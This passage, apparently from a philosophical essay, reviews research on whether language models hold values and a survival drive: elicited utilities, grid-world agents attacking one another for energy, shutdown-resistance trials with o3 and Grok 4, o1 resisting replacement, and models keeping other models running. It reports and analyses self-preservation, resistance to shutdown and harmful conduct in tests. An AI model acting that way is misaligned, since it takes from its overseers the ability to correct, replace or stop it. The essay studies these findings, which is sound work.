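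One improvement would be to let models answer that they have no preference. Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested several leading models and found that the preferences such methods reveal can shift considerably with the format of the question. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore not extend to every format.

It is harder to tell whose preferences the method measures. The researchers also told a model that it was a particular politician and calculated utilities from its answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders had almost the same preferences as the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (a correlation of 0.98) but very different ones from the simulated Donald Trump (0.13). One model can therefore produce very different sets of preferences, as a novelist can for her characters. A novelist also has values of her own. A model's ordinary answers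 might likewise reflect its own values, or the helpful assistant might be one more character, and we can't tell which from choices between "A" and "B".

The choices also conflict with what models claim about themselves. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The utilities also implied that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A person can also have a bias she would disown, and we would then look at how she reacted to discovering it.

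There is a little evidence about whether models keep their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions so that its choices would match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Being able to change a model's preferences doesn't show that it had no values, since a brain injury can change a person's preferences too. Larger models tended to give low utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, but the researchers say it doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

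The models in this study therefore ranked outcomes, which is part of having a value system. There is much less evidence that they applied the ranking across situations or judged their other preferences by it.

### Survival in a simulated world

Preferring one's own wellbeing on a questionnaire is not the same as having a drive to persist. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami let models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The agents used up energy as they moved and got more by finding food. The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but their prompt included a warning that an agent without energy would "die" and a mention that agents could kill others for their energy.

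In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with little energy left and no food anywhere. In another, an agent had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area, with a warning in the prompt that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Shared energy | Kept to the task despite the poison |
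|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

All six models kept to the task every time when the path was safe. A single survival instinct that is stronger in some models than in others does not easily explain their other behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy when it had little left, but it avoided the poison as often as GPT-4o did.

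The percentages are also unreliable. Each is a multiple of one sixth, so each may come from only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary prompt and in one of six under the game prompt. If mentioning a game made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

The poison experiment was meant to make agents choose between survival and the task, but an agent that expected to die on the way would not help its task by continuing. GPT-4.1 always continued, and on average it got less than half as far as it did on safe ground, presumably because the poison killed it.

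Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing, because people usually write about decisions with their own survival in mind. They also think GPT-4o's restraint when the situation was called a game shows that its aggression elsewhere came from a genuine survival instinct. But that label also changes the kind of story the model is continuing, and characters in stories about games don't usually behave like starving people. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models form goals of their own or only follow learned patterns.

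### How models respond to shutdown

Several groups have studied whether a model will let people switch it off in the middle of a task. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. In the May 2025 trials, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 out of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, by Cheng Siong Chin, reviews this work and similar studies.

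Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by Thorstad, reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they were not told to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interrupted its work, and 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else. Chin reports a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 even under strong instructions, so its exact rate is uncertain, but Thorstad and Chin both identify it as the most resistant model.

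In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment to find out why models resisted shutdown. They examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped when the researchers explained exactly how to comply, or told them that a more capable system would replace them and that they would not survive.

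A model that wanted above all to survive should have objected most strongly in that last case. But Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again. The results may differ because a replacement can finish the work, as a better machine could finish the beetle catalogue. That would support the idea that models resist for the sake of the task, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

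Other researchers have studied how models behave when they discover a plan to replace them. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 tried to prevent its replacement in about 2 per cent of tests after receiving a strongly worded goal. Such behaviour was rarer without the strong wording, but it did not disappear. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on tests of 16 models from several companies, using scenarios designed to leave the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. Most of the models did something harmful in at least some of the scenarios.

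In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI had cut the rate of one such behaviour from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models rarely or never show the behaviour on the original test. This is encouraging, but a low rate on a known test is limited evidence, because in the earlier study Claude misbehaved more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real.

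### Four explanations

A model might resist shutdown because staying on helps it finish a task, because its instructions are unclear, because it is imitating human writing, or because it wants to survive as an end in itself. These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When the task is finished | When the instruction to stop is unmistakable | When only the story around the shutdown changes |
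|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is a means to the task | It stops resisting | It resists only if it ranks the task above the instruction | Little changes |
| The instructions are ambiguous | It stops resisting | It stops resisting | Little changes |
| It imitates human writing | It does what people in such stories do | It does what people in such stories do | A lot may change |
| Survival is a final end | It goes on resisting | It goes on resisting unless it ranks obedience higher | Little changes |

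The first two explanations can both be true. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to finish a report tonight and also to leave when the caretaker locks up at five. If the clerk tries to stay, he may be unsure which order takes priority, but he wants to stay only to finish the report. This seems to best explain the behavior of o3 and GPT-5, which almost always complied when the prompt told them to.

Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation for Grok 4's behaviour if it really did resist shutdown 67 per cent of the time after the prompt said which order took priority. Palisade's researchers suggest a cause that could apply to several models. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems, which may also teach the models to get round obstacles. A model trained this way could resist shutdown out of habit, without working out that it needs to stay on.

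The effect of Anthropic's stories suggests that imitation plays some part. Earlier, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers that an AI judge considered best for humanity, and it became much less likely to say that it wanted power or survival. The researchers don't assume that models have desires, and a model might stop saying that it wants to survive but still act as if it does.

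In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models sometimes also acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. A wish to preserve oneself would not explain this. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming them. If they have such an aversion, their behaviour is more like concern for others than a survival instinct.

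Imitation could also lead a model to value something for its own sake, just as payment led the girl at the piano to love music. So evidence that models learned survival behaviour from people doesn't settle what role that behaviour now plays in their choices.

Once a model had finished its task, as in the test for the beetle cataloguer, we could let it choose between stopping and giving up something it otherwise prefers in order to keep running, without giving it any instructions about shutdown. If it chose to keep running however we described the situation, it would probably want to survive for its own sake. Obeying a clear order to shut down would be weaker evidence that it didn't want to survive, since a soldier may obey an order to stay at his post and still badly want to live. To test whether a model was imitating human writing about survival, developers could train two similar models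 and remove all writing about death and survival from one model's training material. This would be expensive, and they would inevitably miss some because so much human writing touches on survival.

Most of the shutdown results come from models that still had work to do, so they can't show that a model values survival for its own sake. The experiment with two hungry agents on a grid is a better test, because the agents had no task to finish. GPT-4o often attacked anyway, which is some evidence against the view that survival is only ever a means to a task. But it apparently attacked much less often after one sentence about a game, which looks more like following a story than a settled wish to live.

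### What the explanations imply

If models resist shutdown only to finish their tasks, their goals produce the resistance, which is the reverse of the claim that a drive to persist produces values. If they resist only because their instructions are unclear, they have no general tendency to preserve themselves, and their preferences must have come from something else.

Imitation gives the causal claim more support, though indirectly. A drive to persist may have helped produce human values, which shaped human writing, and models learned their preferences from that writing. An agent could therefore acquire preferences, and perhaps values, from creatures with a drive to persist without having that drive itself.

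Even if survival were a model's final end, its other preferences need not have come from that end, since training could have produced them all together. We could check by removing the wish to survive and seeing what else changed. Kundu and colleagues did something a little like this. Their model was less inclined than one trained on more detailed principles to say that it wanted to survive, but people who compared the two judged it almost as helpful and harmless. This suggests that its helpfulness didn't depend on a wish to survive, but only if what it said reflected whether it had such a wish.

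The constitutive claim concerns what a model has at stake, and a model could want to survive without having its existence at stake in Jonas's sense. When its operators switch it off, its file remains on a disk, and they can start it again. Deleting every copy would destroy the model, but its own activity doesn't normally keep those copies in existence.

A model that valued something with nothing at stake would be a counterexample to the constitutive claim. Defenders of the claim can't dismiss the example just because the model has nothing at stake, since that assumes what they need to prove. But consistent preferences alone aren't enough for their opponents to say that the model has values. It would be better evidence of values if a model noticed, without prompting, that it was ranking some people's lives above others', saw this as unfair, and began to treat people more equally in quite different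 tasks. The model would be judging one of its preferences by another concern and acting on that judgment, whether or not its own survival was at stake. Someone who thinks that valuing requires feeling would still ask whether the model minded having been unfair.
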